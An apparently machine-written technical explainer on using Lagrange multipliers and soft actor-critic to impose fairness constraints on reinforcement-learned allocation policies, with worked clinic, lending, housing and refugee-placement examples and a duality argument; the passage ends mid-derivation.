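# Lagrangian methods for balancing efficiency and fairness in reinforcement-learned allocation policies

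## Allocation policies, soft actor-critic and constraints: the basics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to allocation, which means repeatedly deciding who gets a loan, an inspection, a medical visit or a ride when there isn't enough for everyone. A program that learns from reward alone tends to send the resource wherever it yields most, so a group that yields less than another may get very little. Lagrangian methods are one remedy. The designer sets a limit on unfairness, and the program subtracts a penalty from the reward when it exceeds that limit. It learns the weight of this penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training.

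### Handing out a scarce resource, over and over

The shortage can be severe. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, runs a mobile-phone health programme for mothers and employs health workers to telephone them so that fewer drop out. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time, but the health workers can make only 1,000 calls a week. Calling every mother once would take nearly four years, so the programme has to choose whom to call. Since 2020 a system called SAHELI has helped it choose, and *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports sustained gains in mothers' engagement from large field studies, along with statistically significant improvements in health behaviour. SAHELI uses restless bandits, which are closely related to the models below. They treat each mother as a separate small process and link these processes through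 the weekly call budget.

What one person receives affects the others. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that giving one patient an appointment, monitor or outreach call can delay care for another, so a policy's value must include waiting and the distribution of care as well as the benefit to the patients selected.

Decisions also change who needs or asks for the resource later. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulated lender to study this. In the simulation, borrowers who repay become wealthier, while a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying. Because the lender sees repayment only on loans it has made, it also stops learning about that group, and could keep a poor initial estimate of it indefinitely. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic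 Selections*, analyse a model in which a borrower's credit score rises after a success and falls after a default, so lending to people who are likely to default can leave them worse off than refusing them would.

### State, action, policy, return

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the decision-maker observes a *state*, which contains the information it needs to choose an *action*. It takes the action and receives a *reward*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Here, the policy is a neural network.

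In Palit and colleagues' lending model, the state is today's batch of applicants, with their features, requested loans and group. The action is to approve or refuse each applicant. The reward is profit, which is the interest on repaid loans minus the full amount of any loans that default. This reward leads to exclusion because, at 10% interest, a loan makes money on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds about 91%. If most members of a group have an 88% chance of repaying, a lender that maximises immediate profit refuses them, although the great majority would have repaid.

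A single step's reward is the wrong thing to maximise when today's decision shapes tomorrow's applicants. The target is the *return*, the expected sum of rewards over time:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Some formulations average rewards over time instead. Either way, one can compute a return for any signal, including visits to a district or the gap between two groups, so fairness can be handled with the same tools as profit. Comparing groups also requires data on who belongs to each one. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) extends the MDP to encode individuals and groups explicitly, for hiring and fraud checks.

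### How soft actor-critic learns

An actor-critic method trains two kinds of network together. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. The *actor* is the policy, and training shifts its probability towards actions with high estimated Q-values.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used method of this kind. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced it in January. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) followed in December, simplifying the critic and automating the tuning of the setting that had given users the most trouble.

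The word "soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. SAC maximises the sum of r + αH, where H is the *entropy* of the policy in the current state (zero if the policy always takes the same action, largest if it picks uniformly) and α is the *temperature*, the weight on that bonus. If the policy can take any form, the resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Suppose there are only two actions and their values differ by 1. The policy takes the worse one 48% of the time at α = 10, 27% of the time at α = 1, and about once in 22,000 tries at α = 0.1. The bonus keeps the program trying alternatives for longer before it settles, which matters in allocation because a group that nobody serves generates no data.

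In the December version, training repeats this cycle:

1. The actor chooses an action. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay pool*.
2. The program draws a random batch of old records from the pool. For each record it computes a target: the reward, plus γ times the value of the next state. It gets that value by sampling a fresh action a′ from the current actor in the next state s′, taking the lower of the two critics' estimates, and subtracting α log π(a′|s′), which is the entropy bonus. Both critics move towards the target.
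3. The actor changes its probabilities so as to raise Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s), again with the lower of the two critics.
4. The temperature rises if the policy's average entropy is below a chosen level and falls if it is above.

Soft actor-critic uses two critics because training the actor to favor actions with high estimated values also leads it to favor actions that a critic overestimates. Two separately trained networks seldom make the same error for the same state and action, so using the lower estimate reduces this problem with little extra computation. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a simulated humanoid with one critic, but two made learning significantly faster. In step 2, the values come from slowly updated copies of the critics, so the target doesn't shift abruptly with every update.

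SAC needs relatively little new experience because it learns from each record in its replay pool many times. Many rival methods need new experience for nearly every update and then discard it. In December the team reported that a four-legged robot had learned to walk from about two hours of real-world training. That evidence comes from robots with continuous actions such as motor torques, and SAC needs some adaptation to choose between approving and refusing. Palit and colleagues, who include SAC among their learners, have the policy produce scores for and against approval from a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1.

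In the January paper, the user had to balance reward against entropy by scaling the rewards. If the rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniform and failed to exploit them, and if they were too large, it became nearly deterministic early and stopped improving. The December paper replaced this tuning with a minimum average entropy and adjusted α until the policy met it. α is therefore already a Lagrange multiplier, for a constraint on the policy's randomness. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind such updates assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but they found that the method still worked.

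### A clinic with two districts

Take a mobile clinic that visits one of two districts each day. A visit to district A yields 1.0 units of health benefit and a visit to district B yields 0.6. The health authority requires that B receive at least 40% of visits. If p is the chance of visiting B on any day, the average daily benefit is

(1 − p) × 1.0 + p × 0.6 = 1 − 0.4p.

A policy that maximizes only benefit sets p = 0 and never visits B. Each extra visit to B lowers the benefit, so the best policy that satisfies the fairness rule visits B only as often as required, with p = 0.4. Its benefit is 0.84, which is 0.16 less than the benefit of serving only A.

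Jabbari and Wang define the *price of fairness* as one minus the ratio of the best fair utility to the best utility, in the worst case over all versions of the problem. For this one clinic the value is 1 − 0.84/1.0, again 0.16. The clinic is a static problem, since a visit today doesn't change tomorrow's need. Jabbari and Wang show that in their one-round model the price can come arbitrarily close to 1 as the permitted gap between groups shrinks to zero, but that over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising people's scores keep it low.

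The best fair policy here is a random mixture. In an ordinary MDP, some policy without any randomness is usually optimal, but constraints can change this. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints there is an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a non-random one. The clinic has one constraint and uses one extra action. A fixed rota with two days in every five at B would do equally well, but the policy would then have to know what day it is. Removing the randomness after training can break the constraint. Haarnoja and colleagues often evaluate a trained SAC policy by its average action instead of a random draw, because it scores better. The equivalent for the clinic would be to choose the likelier district every morning, which would mean never visiting B.

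### The constraint and its price

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds one or more limits to an MDP. With a single fairness requirement the problem is

maximise J(π) subject to G(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the reward return, G(π) is measured unfairness and d is the *fairness limit*. The *violation* is G(π) − d, positive when the policy breaks the constraint. For the clinic, G can be the share of visits that go to A, with d = 0.6. The violation is then 0.4 − p: it is 0.4 if the clinic never visits B, zero at p = 0.4, and −0.1, meaning some slack, if B gets half the visits.

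The simplest way to handle the requirement is to pick a penalty by hand and subtract it from the reward, but nobody knows in advance which penalty leads to which level of unfairness. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) remark in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. A limit is usually much easier to state. A health authority can specify "40% of visits" but would struggle to say how many units of benefit one percentage point of B's share is worth.

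The Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty whose size the program has to find:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(G(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is a price, in units of reward per unit of violation. At λ = 2, a violation of 0.1 costs the policy 0.2. The policy tries to make L large while λ moves to make it small, by a step known as the *dual update*:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(G(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. While the policy breaks the limit the price climbs, and while there is slack the price falls, though never below zero. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant and makes no difference to which policy is best. The policy in effect maximises J − λG, an ordinary reward with a penalty in it, and this is why almost any reinforcement-learning method can do that half of the work. The limit d acts only through the price.

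If the limit lowers the best achievable reward, as the 40% rule does, the constraint is *binding* and its multiplier settles above zero. A rule that B must get at least 0% of visits would have a multiplier of zero. Whether the right multiplier is enough to recover the best fair policy depends on the duality gap, which Paternain and colleagues prove is zero under fairly mild conditions.

Sign conventions vary across the literature. Paternain and colleagues require certain returns to be *at least* some level c, so they add λ(V − c) where the formula above subtracts λ(G − d). The two terms are the same when G = −V and d = −c.

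### From queues to robots to fairness

The Lagrangian treatment of constrained decision processes is older than deep learning. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, developed the approach and its associated linear programs for problems with countably many states, where the whole model can in principle be written down. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, extended it to algorithms that learn from experience. The key idea was to update the actor and critic quickly and the multiplier slowly, so that the policy has time to respond to one multiplier value before the next. Borkar's algorithm kept its estimates in a look-up table. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, removed that restriction and allowed several constraints at once.

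*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) extended the Lagrangian approach to neural networks. Its algorithm, RCPO, trains the critic on the penalised reward r − λc, where c is the cost at each step, and updates the multiplier λ on the slowest of three timescales. In one set of experiments, six simulated robots had to move while keeping average motor torque under 25%. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, one walking robot averaged 13.6%, far below the limit, and lost a lot of reward, while a swimming robot averaged 32.8%. With a learned multiplier, all six ended near or below the limit, although three were slightly over it, the highest at 26.7%. A learned multiplier pushes a policy towards its limit during training but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will meet it.

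Most of this work was about safety, and much of it still is. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) uses the same Lagrangian, with costs in place of unfairness, for robots that must avoid hazards and obey speed limits. Fairness researchers have adopted the method with few changes. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) sets a minimum for an index of how evenly a team of learning agents shares its work, and the lender in Palit and colleagues' work learns a multiplier on the gap between two groups' wealth or approval rates.

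Constraint methods from robotics do not transfer simply to fairness. A robot's torque can be measured at each step and summed over time. As Jabbari and Wang point out, a fairness constraint aims to equalise some statistic across groups, and a gap between groups cannot be measured from a single loan or clinic visit.

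## Writing a fairness requirement as a constraint

The mobile clinic's rule that district B must get at least 40% of visits involves four choices. It is defined in terms of visits rather than health. It applies over the long run, so a week with no visit to B doesn't break it. It sets a minimum for B instead of comparing B with A. And it applies to the expected share, so B could get less than 40% in a single run of the programme. A different choice on any of these points could lead to a very different best policy.

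### What to measure

The easiest thing to measure is the decision itself. *Demographic parity* requires that each group receives the resource at the same rate:

P(a = 1 | A) = P(a = 1 | B),

where a = 1 means that the decision-maker approves the loan or makes the visit. Groups may differ, though, in how many of their members qualify. *Equal opportunity* therefore compares only the people who do, such as borrowers who would repay:

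P(a = 1 | y = 1, A) = P(a = 1 | y = 1, B),

where y = 1 marks a qualified person. *Equalised odds* adds the same equation for y = 0, so that the groups match on wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that all of these rates have the same form, a group's *supply* divided by its *demand*:

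| Requirement | Supply | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Members approved | All members who apply |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified members approved | All qualified members |
| Equalised odds | The same, plus a second count of unqualified members approved | The same, plus a second count of all unqualified members |
| Accuracy parity | Members for whom the decision was correct | All members who apply |

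Error rates are hard to measure outside a simulation, because a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its count of a group's qualified members is therefore partly a guess.

A fairness requirement can also concern the service a group receives over time. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate return for each group, using a reward that may differ from the decision-maker's. In its lending example, the bank's reward is its profit, while an applicant's reward is 1 for each loan granted and 0 for each refusal. Other requirements can concern later outcomes, such as whether a refugee finds work or a borrower's credit score rises.

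The choice of what to equalize matters even for the clinic. If the two districts must get equal numbers of visits, the clinic splits its days evenly and produces 0.8 units of health benefit a day. If they must get equal health benefit, district B needs 62.5% of the visits, because each visit there does less good, and the total falls to 0.75 units a day.

### Gaps, ratios, minimums and indices

Write G_A for the return of whatever signal measures what group A gets, and G_B likewise. The main ways to compare groups are:

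- a gap: |G_A − G_B| ≤ ε
- a ratio: G_B / G_A ≥ c
- a minimum guarantee: G_B ≥ c
- an inequality index, such as the Gini coefficient for k groups: Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2k Σᵢ Gᵢ) ≤ c

In the notation of the previous section, the gap form sets G(π) = |G_A − G_B|, with ε as the fairness limit.

The clinic could satisfy a gap constraint by serving no one, since the gap between groups would then be zero. Satija and colleagues warn about milder versions of this problem. In one of their experiments, small and large simulated agents had to find their way through a maze. The small agents had a shorter route, but under the fairness constraint they did not learn to use it until the large agents were reaching the goal reliably. The constraint narrowed the gap partly by making the better-off group worse off.

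A minimum guarantee cannot be met by serving every group badly, but the minimum may be unachievable, and it doesn't limit how far one group can get ahead of another. An index such as the Gini coefficient condenses outcomes for many groups into one number, which is convenient for a team of twenty agents but can hide a neglected group. If nine groups out of ten get one unit each and the tenth gets nothing, the Gini coefficient is only 0.1.

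*Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for choosing the minimum in a fairness constraint, and one of its examples shows how much the choice matters. Two locations have 50 places each, and two groups have 50 refugees each. Members of group A find work with probability 0.9 in location 1 and 0.7 in location 2. For group B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Maximising employment sends all of A to location 1 and all of B to location 2, for an expected 50 jobs.

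The *random* rule requires each group to do at least as well as it would under random assignment, which means an employment rate of at least 0.8 for A and 0.15 for B. Only an even split of both groups achieves this, and it yields 47.5 jobs. The *maxmin* rule raises the employment rate of the worst-off group as high as possible. That sends all of B to location 1, where its employment rate is 0.2, and yields 45 jobs. The *proportionally optimised* rule gives each group a share of the places in proportion to its size, and sets the group's minimum at the best it could do by arranging its own members within that share. Here the minimums are the same as under the random rule, because the members of each group are identical.

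### Why a gap takes two multipliers

The Lagrangian method needs a signal that the program can add to the reward at each step. An absolute difference between two returns isn't the return of any such signal, but the plain difference is. So the designer splits the gap constraint in two:

G_A − G_B ≤ ε and G_B − G_A ≤ ε.

Both inequalities are linear in the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), the long-run frequency with which the policy visits state s and takes action a there. If g_A(s, a) is what group A gets in one step, then

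G_A = Σ ρ(s, a) g_A(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Discounted returns work the same way with discounted frequencies. The difference G_A − G_B is then a weighted sum too, with weights g_A − g_B. Satija and colleagues use this to solve small problems exactly. If one knows the transition probabilities, the search for the best fair policy is a linear programme in ρ, and the policy follows from the solution by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s.

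Each inequality gets its own multiplier:

L = J − λ₁(G_A − G_B − ε) − λ₂(G_B − G_A − ε).

When ε is above zero, the two constraints can't both bind, so at least one multiplier is zero at the optimum. Only the difference λ₁ − λ₂ affects the policy. It is subtracted from the value of serving one group and added to the value of serving the other. Suppose the clinic's shares of visits may differ by at most 0.2. The best policy gives B 40% of visits, with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0. A visit to A is then worth 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a visit to B is worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so with these multipliers the clinic gains nothing by favouring A.

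The number of inequalities grows quickly. With k groups there are k(k − 1) of them, or 20 for five groups. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, show how they combine in a policy for allocating housing in Los Angeles. For each person, the policy picks the type of help with the highest value of

estimated outcome − price of that type of help − group adjustment.

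The group adjustment is the sum of the multipliers from every comparison that involves the person's group, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, divided by the group's share of the population. A positive adjustment makes it harder for that group to get the help, and a negative one makes it easier.

### Adding up rates over time

An approval rate changes from day to day, and there are two ways to combine the daily figures. One can compare the groups' rates each day and add up the differences, or add up approvals and applications first and divide at the end. Xu and colleagues argue for dividing at the end. They define S_g and D_g as the returns of group g's supply and demand, that is, the expected discounted sums of each over time. The group's *long-term benefit rate* is S_g / D_g, and the requirement, which they call Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, limits the difference between the best-served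 and worst-served groups:

max S_g / D_g − min S_g / D_g ≤ ε.

Their example is a bank with blue and red applicants over two days:

| Approvals | Day 1 | Day 2 | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 101 |
| Red | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 101 |

On each day the two groups have the same approval rate, so the daily differences add up to zero. But over the two days combined, the bank approved about 99% of blue applicants and about 1% of red ones, a difference of 99/101.

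Suppose the bank gives its single red approval on day 1 instead. The totals stay the same, but the daily gaps become 0.01 and 1. One approval moves the rate by 1 percentage point on the busy day and by 100 on the quiet day, so a policy trained to keep daily gaps small would avoid approving red applicants on the busy day and favour them on the quiet one. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination, because people in the same group count for more or less depending on when they apply.

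The daily rates have some merit. On day 1 the bank refused everyone and on day 2 it approved everyone, so no red applicant fared worse than a blue applicant who came on the same day. If the bank has no influence on when people apply, one could reasonably call its decisions even-handed and the timing unlucky. The benefit rate can also miss unequal treatment, since a bank that lends only to blue applicants in spring and only to red ones in autumn can get a perfect score. Discounting brings back some of the problem the benefit rate was meant to solve, because with γ below 1 an early approval counts for more than a late one.

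How easily a rate fits the Lagrangian method depends on the comparison. A minimum for one group is simple. As long as demand is positive,

S_B / D_B ≥ c is the same as S_B − cD_B ≥ 0.

The left side is the return of an ordinary signal. With c = 0.4, each approved applicant from group B adds 0.6 and each refused one subtracts 0.4. The difference between two groups' rates doesn't simplify in this way. Multiplying S_A / D_A − S_B / D_B ≤ ε by both demands gives

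S_A D_B − S_B D_A ≤ ε D_A D_B,

which contains products of returns. It is quadratic in the occupancy measure, and no signal that the program could add up step by step has this as its return.

If the policy can't affect who applies, D_A and D_B are constants and the constraint is linear. Otherwise, the designer can pick a level c and require every group's rate to lie between c and c + ε. Each limit is linear, but the best c is unknown, so the designer may have to train a policy for several values of c.

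Xu and colleagues take a third route and work with small changes. If a small change in the policy alters supply by ΔS and demand by ΔD, the rate S / D changes by about

(ΔS − (S / D) ΔD) / D.

This is the same signal as for a minimum guarantee, with c set to the group's current rate, which the program re-estimates as the policy changes. The method uses a fixed penalty on the squared gap instead of a learned multiplier. Training this way reduced the gap in three simulated allocation problems.

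No version of the rate puts a limit on demand itself. If a group that the lender keeps refusing stops applying, as in Palit and colleagues' simulation, its demand shrinks and its approval rate may look healthy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding terms to the objective that keep demand from becoming too small or, where demand means new infections, too large.

### Every step, the whole period, or several tasks

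Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require fairness at every step h of an episode:

|P(a_h = 1 | A) − P(a_h = 1 | B)| ≤ ε for h = 1, …, H,

or the equivalent for qualified people only. With two groups and the eight steps of their experiments, that makes sixteen inequalities. The attraction is that a policy can't make up for neglecting a group now by promising to favour it later, which matters if the people it neglects now won't be there later. In their model each person faces a decision at every step, so parity at each step implies parity over the episode. The two-day bank shows that this implication fails once the number of applicants varies.

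Stepwise constraints are harder to solve and to estimate. Deng and colleagues' policy takes a person's credit score as input but not whether the person is qualified, so it must approve qualified and unqualified people with the same score equally often. In terms of occupancy measures, this condition is an equation between ratios, which makes even demographic parity a quadratically constrained problem. Such problems are NP-hard in general. Estimation is hardest for equal opportunity, because the tolerance their method needs during learning grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest probability that a group member is qualified.

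Satija and colleagues instead constrain the return of each group over the whole process:

|J_i − J_j| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j,

where J_i is the expected return of group i under its own reward. A policy can serve one group early and another late so long as the totals come out close. This leaves the decision-maker more freedom, and the constraint is linear in the occupancy measure. Their model does leave out one feature of allocation: each person moves through the process independently, so a loan to one applicant never uses up money that another could have had. In the clinic a visit to B is a visit that A doesn't get. The algebra is the same, but the groups then share one occupancy measure and improving one group's return often lowers the other's.

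They are also stricter in that they want the constraint to hold throughout learning as well as at the end. For small problems, they prove that this is possible with high probability. However, the designer must supply a policy that already satisfies the constraint by some margin, which the program uses until it has enough data. In their lending example, the starting policy approves everyone, which is fair by their measure but barely profitable.

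Close returns on one measure don't imply close returns on another. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the limit to every task m at once:

|J_i,m − J_j,m| ≤ ε for every pair of groups and every task.

Song and colleagues tested the idea in a simple simulated river with seven positions, where two groups of swimmers faced different currents. The first task rewarded reaching the far end and the second rewarded swimming past the third position, so both required swimming in the same direction. A policy trained with Satija and colleagues' method to be fair on the first task was clearly unfair on the second. That policy had never seen the second task, so the comparison was bound to favour the new method, and one toy river can't show how common the problem is. Still, fairness failed to carry over even between two similar tasks.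 In one of Song and colleagues' motivating examples, a recommender that equalises clicks between age groups may not equalise how long they stay. Applying the fairness constraint to every task requires k(k − 1) inequalities for each one.

### Fair on average, unfair every time

Suppose the clinic tosses a coin on the first morning, then visits A every day forever if it lands heads, or B if it lands tails. Each district's expected share of visits is 50%, so the expected gap is zero. The policy therefore satisfies any limit on the gap, as well as the 40% minimum for B, even though in each run one district gets no visits.

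Stepwise constraints don't help, because before the toss each district has a 50% chance of a visit on any given day, so the policy satisfies them at every step too. If the state records where the clinic was yesterday, "go where you went yesterday" is an ordinary policy, and training could well produce it if moving the equipment is expensive.

The trouble is that G_A and G_B are averages over runs. They are the same for this clinic as for one that tosses a new coin every morning, although the second clinic gives B between 40 and 60 of the first 100 visits in about 96% of runs. To tell the two apart, let X_A and X_B be the shares of visits in a single run and compare

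|E[X_A − X_B]| with E|X_A − X_B|.

The gap between averages is zero for both clinics. Over 100 days, the average size of the gap is 1 for the clinic that tosses a coin once and about 0.08 for the clinic that tosses one daily. A designer who cares about individual runs can limit the average size of the gap, or require that the probability of a gap larger than ε be at most a small δ.

In problems where every policy keeps returning to every state, long-run shares are the same in every run, so a constraint on the average also holds in each run. The coin-tossing clinic is an exception because its policy never leaves the district it starts with.

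Where the distinction matters, the stricter constraint takes more computation to enforce. The gap in a single run depends on everything that has happened so far, so the state has to include a running count of visits to each district. This is easy for two districts, but with five districts and 100 days, there are about 4.6 million possible combinations of counts on the last day alone. A neural network can take the counts as inputs without listing every combination, but it still has to learn how to use them.

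Some guarantees cannot hold on every run, however much computing power is available. Freund and colleagues set a minimum employment rate for each group on each sequence of arrivals, because a resettlement programme happens only once and bad luck may not average out. The agency must place each refugee before knowing who comes next. They show that under some rules for setting the minimum, no algorithm can reliably come close to it, even though someone who knew all the arrivals in advance could meet it. With the maxmin rule, no algorithm can in general come close both to every group's minimum and to the best total employment. They therefore use a weaker target, the lower of the minimum for the actual arrivals and its average over all possible arrivals.

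This is even harder for small groups, because luck is less likely to even out across a few people. Freund and colleagues' first algorithm has no meaningful guarantee for very small groups. Their second reserves some places and sometimes gives a member of a struggling group the best available place, regardless of the effect on the total. On American and Dutch data, the two algorithms made outcomes considerably fairer while reducing predicted employment by roughly 1% to 5%. Guaranteeing fairness in individual runs can therefore have little effect on total employment in practice, at least with many arrivals and a good model of who will find work where.

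### Decisions or outcomes?

The sharpest disagreement is about what to measure. The best case for measuring outcomes comes from Los Angeles. Tang and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the local homelessness authority, which found that Black people made up 9% of the county's population and 40% of its homeless population. Permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind of help, went to all racial groups at nearly equal rates, but Black residents who received it returned to homelessness more often. A constraint on decisions would have been slack, so its multiplier would have fallen to zero and the policy would not have changed.

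Another objection applies to lending, where a loan can leave the borrower worse off, as in Jabbari and Wang's model. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise fairness measures based on how well the decision-maker does with each group, because the lender's interest and the group's can diverge in repeated lending. Satija and colleagues' applicant reward avoids that mistake but counts every loan as a gain, even one that ends in default. Blandin and Kash propose rewarding the policy directly for raising each group's qualification and narrowing the difference between groups. They show that with suitable weights the policy satisfies a "no-harm" principle.

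The main reason to measure decisions rather than outcomes is that an agency can observe and control them more easily. It knows at once whom it housed, and anyone can check the figures. Outcomes take months or years to appear. They also depend on rents, jobs and discrimination, which the agency can't control, so equalising them through housing alone might require a very unequal allocation or, with a gap constraint, worse results for the group that is doing well. Above all, training for equal outcomes requires an estimate of what would happen to each person under each kind of help. Tang and colleagues estimate this from historical records, since withholding housing for an experiment would be unethical. If the estimates are biased against a group, the policy will satisfy the constraint according to the estimates but not in actual outcomes.

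The two kinds of constraint also direct help to different people within a group. In Tang and colleagues' policy, a constraint on decisions adds the same bonus for every member of a group that gets too little of some type of help. A constraint on outcomes multiplies the estimated outcomes of a group that is falling behind, so it most favors the members expected to gain most. This is an advantage if the estimates are good, but the flat bonus is safer if they are poor.

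For a clinic visit or a ride, where receiving the service is most of the benefit, a constraint on decisions or service seems the better choice because it needs less data and leaves less room for error. For loans, and for housing when the evidence resembles that from Los Angeles, such a constraint can miss the harm entirely, so the designer needs some constraint on outcomes even if the estimates are rough. In those cases, a minimum guarantee is better than a limit on the gap between groups, because nobody can satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off. A designer can also impose both kinds of constraint, each with its own multiplier, if some policy can satisfy both. Tang and colleagues found that either kind alone reduced efficiency very little in their housing data.

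## When a multiplier can recover the best fair policy

Once a designer has written fairness as a limit on a return, the Lagrangian method searches for a multiplier λ at which an ordinary reward-maximising policy is also the best fair policy. Such a multiplier may not exist, and even if it does, knowing it may not be enough to find the policy.

### Every price gives an upper bound

Fix a price λ and find the highest score that any policy can reach, fair or unfair:

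D(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ(G(π) − d)].

Let P* be the reward of the best fair policy. That policy's violation is zero or negative, so its score is at least P* for every λ ≥ 0. The highest score over all policies must be at least as high, so D(λ) ≥ P*. This result, called *weak duality*, holds for any problem of this kind. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound, D* = min D(λ), and the duality gap is D* − P*.

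The dual problem is much easier than the original one. For any single policy, the score is a straight line in λ that starts at J(π) when λ = 0 and has slope d − G(π). D(λ) is the highest of these lines at each λ, so it is convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum, however complicated the policies are. Its slope is d − G(π) for the policy that is best at that λ, so the dual update is a step downhill on D. The dual problem also has only one unknown per constraint, while the policy may have millions.

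### The clinic's price

In the clinic, p is the share of visits to district B, the benefit is 1 − 0.4p and the violation is 0.4 − p. The score is therefore

1 − 0.4p − λ(0.4 − p) = 1 − 0.4λ + (λ − 0.4)p.

Whether a higher p helps depends only on whether λ is above 0.4:

| Price | Best policy at that price | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Always visit A | 1 − 0.4λ |
| Exactly 0.4 | Any p | 0.84 |
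| Above 0.4 | Always visit B | 0.6 + 0.6λ |

The lowest point is 0.84, at λ = 0.4. The best fair policy also has a benefit of 0.84, so the duality gap is zero. This value of λ means that each extra percentage point of visits to B lowers the daily benefit by 0.004 units, so a rule of 41% instead of 40% would lower it to 0.836.

If the clinic must choose one district permanently, only "always B" satisfies the rule, and it earns 0.6. The dual function doesn't change, because at every multiplier one of the two fixed choices was already among the best policies. D* is therefore still 0.84, and the duality gap is 0.24. A multiplier above 0.4 selects B, but B then gets more visits than the rule requires, so the dual update lowers the multiplier until the clinic switches back to A.

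### Why the gap is zero when policies can mix

Paternain and colleagues prove that D* = P* for constraints on discounted returns if the reward and fairness signals stay within fixed bounds. The policy may use any probability distribution over actions in each state. At least one policy must also satisfy every constraint by some margin (*Slater's condition*).

The result isn't obvious, because a policy's return need not be concave in its action probabilities. Suppose the clinic has two days and a two-dose vaccine that protects district B only if the clinic goes there on both. One policy always goes to B and earns 1, and another never does and earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes to B with probability one half each day. It earns 0.25, which is less than 0.5, the average of the two returns. In optimisation generally, this kind of nonconcavity can produce a duality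 gap.

Averaging the two occupancy measures instead removes the sag. The averaged frequencies describe a clinic that goes to B on the first day with probability one half. On the second day it returns to B if it was there on the first, and otherwise stays away. This policy earns 0.5. The proof works the same way in general:

1. Describe each policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), in which every return is linear, as the previous section showed.
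2. A set of nonnegative numbers ρ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one *flow equation* for each state s′:

   Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

   where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the last sum runs over all s and a. The left side is how often the policy is in s′, and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there.
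3. These equations are linear, so the average of two valid occupancy measures is valid too and belongs to some policy.
4. Take the best policy for one fairness limit and the best policy for another. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy with the average of their rewards and no more than the average of the two limits. So at the halfway limit, the best reward is at least halfway between the two. The trade-off curve has no dents.
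5. Maximising J − λG amounts to lowering a straight line of slope λ until it touches the trade-off curve. If the curve has no dents, some line touches it at the chosen limit, and that line's slope is the optimal multiplier. The upper bound at this price is exactly P*.

Paternain and colleagues do this for continuous states and actions. For finite problems, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) write the problem as a linear programme in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that strong duality, meaning a zero gap, then holds whenever at least one policy meets the limit, even if none meets it with room to spare.

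The main use of slack is to keep the multiplier from becoming enormous. Suppose some policy earns J₀ and beats the limit by a margin ζ. At the optimal price λ* its score is J₀ + λ*ζ, which can't exceed D* = P*, so

λ* ≤ (P* − J₀) / ζ.

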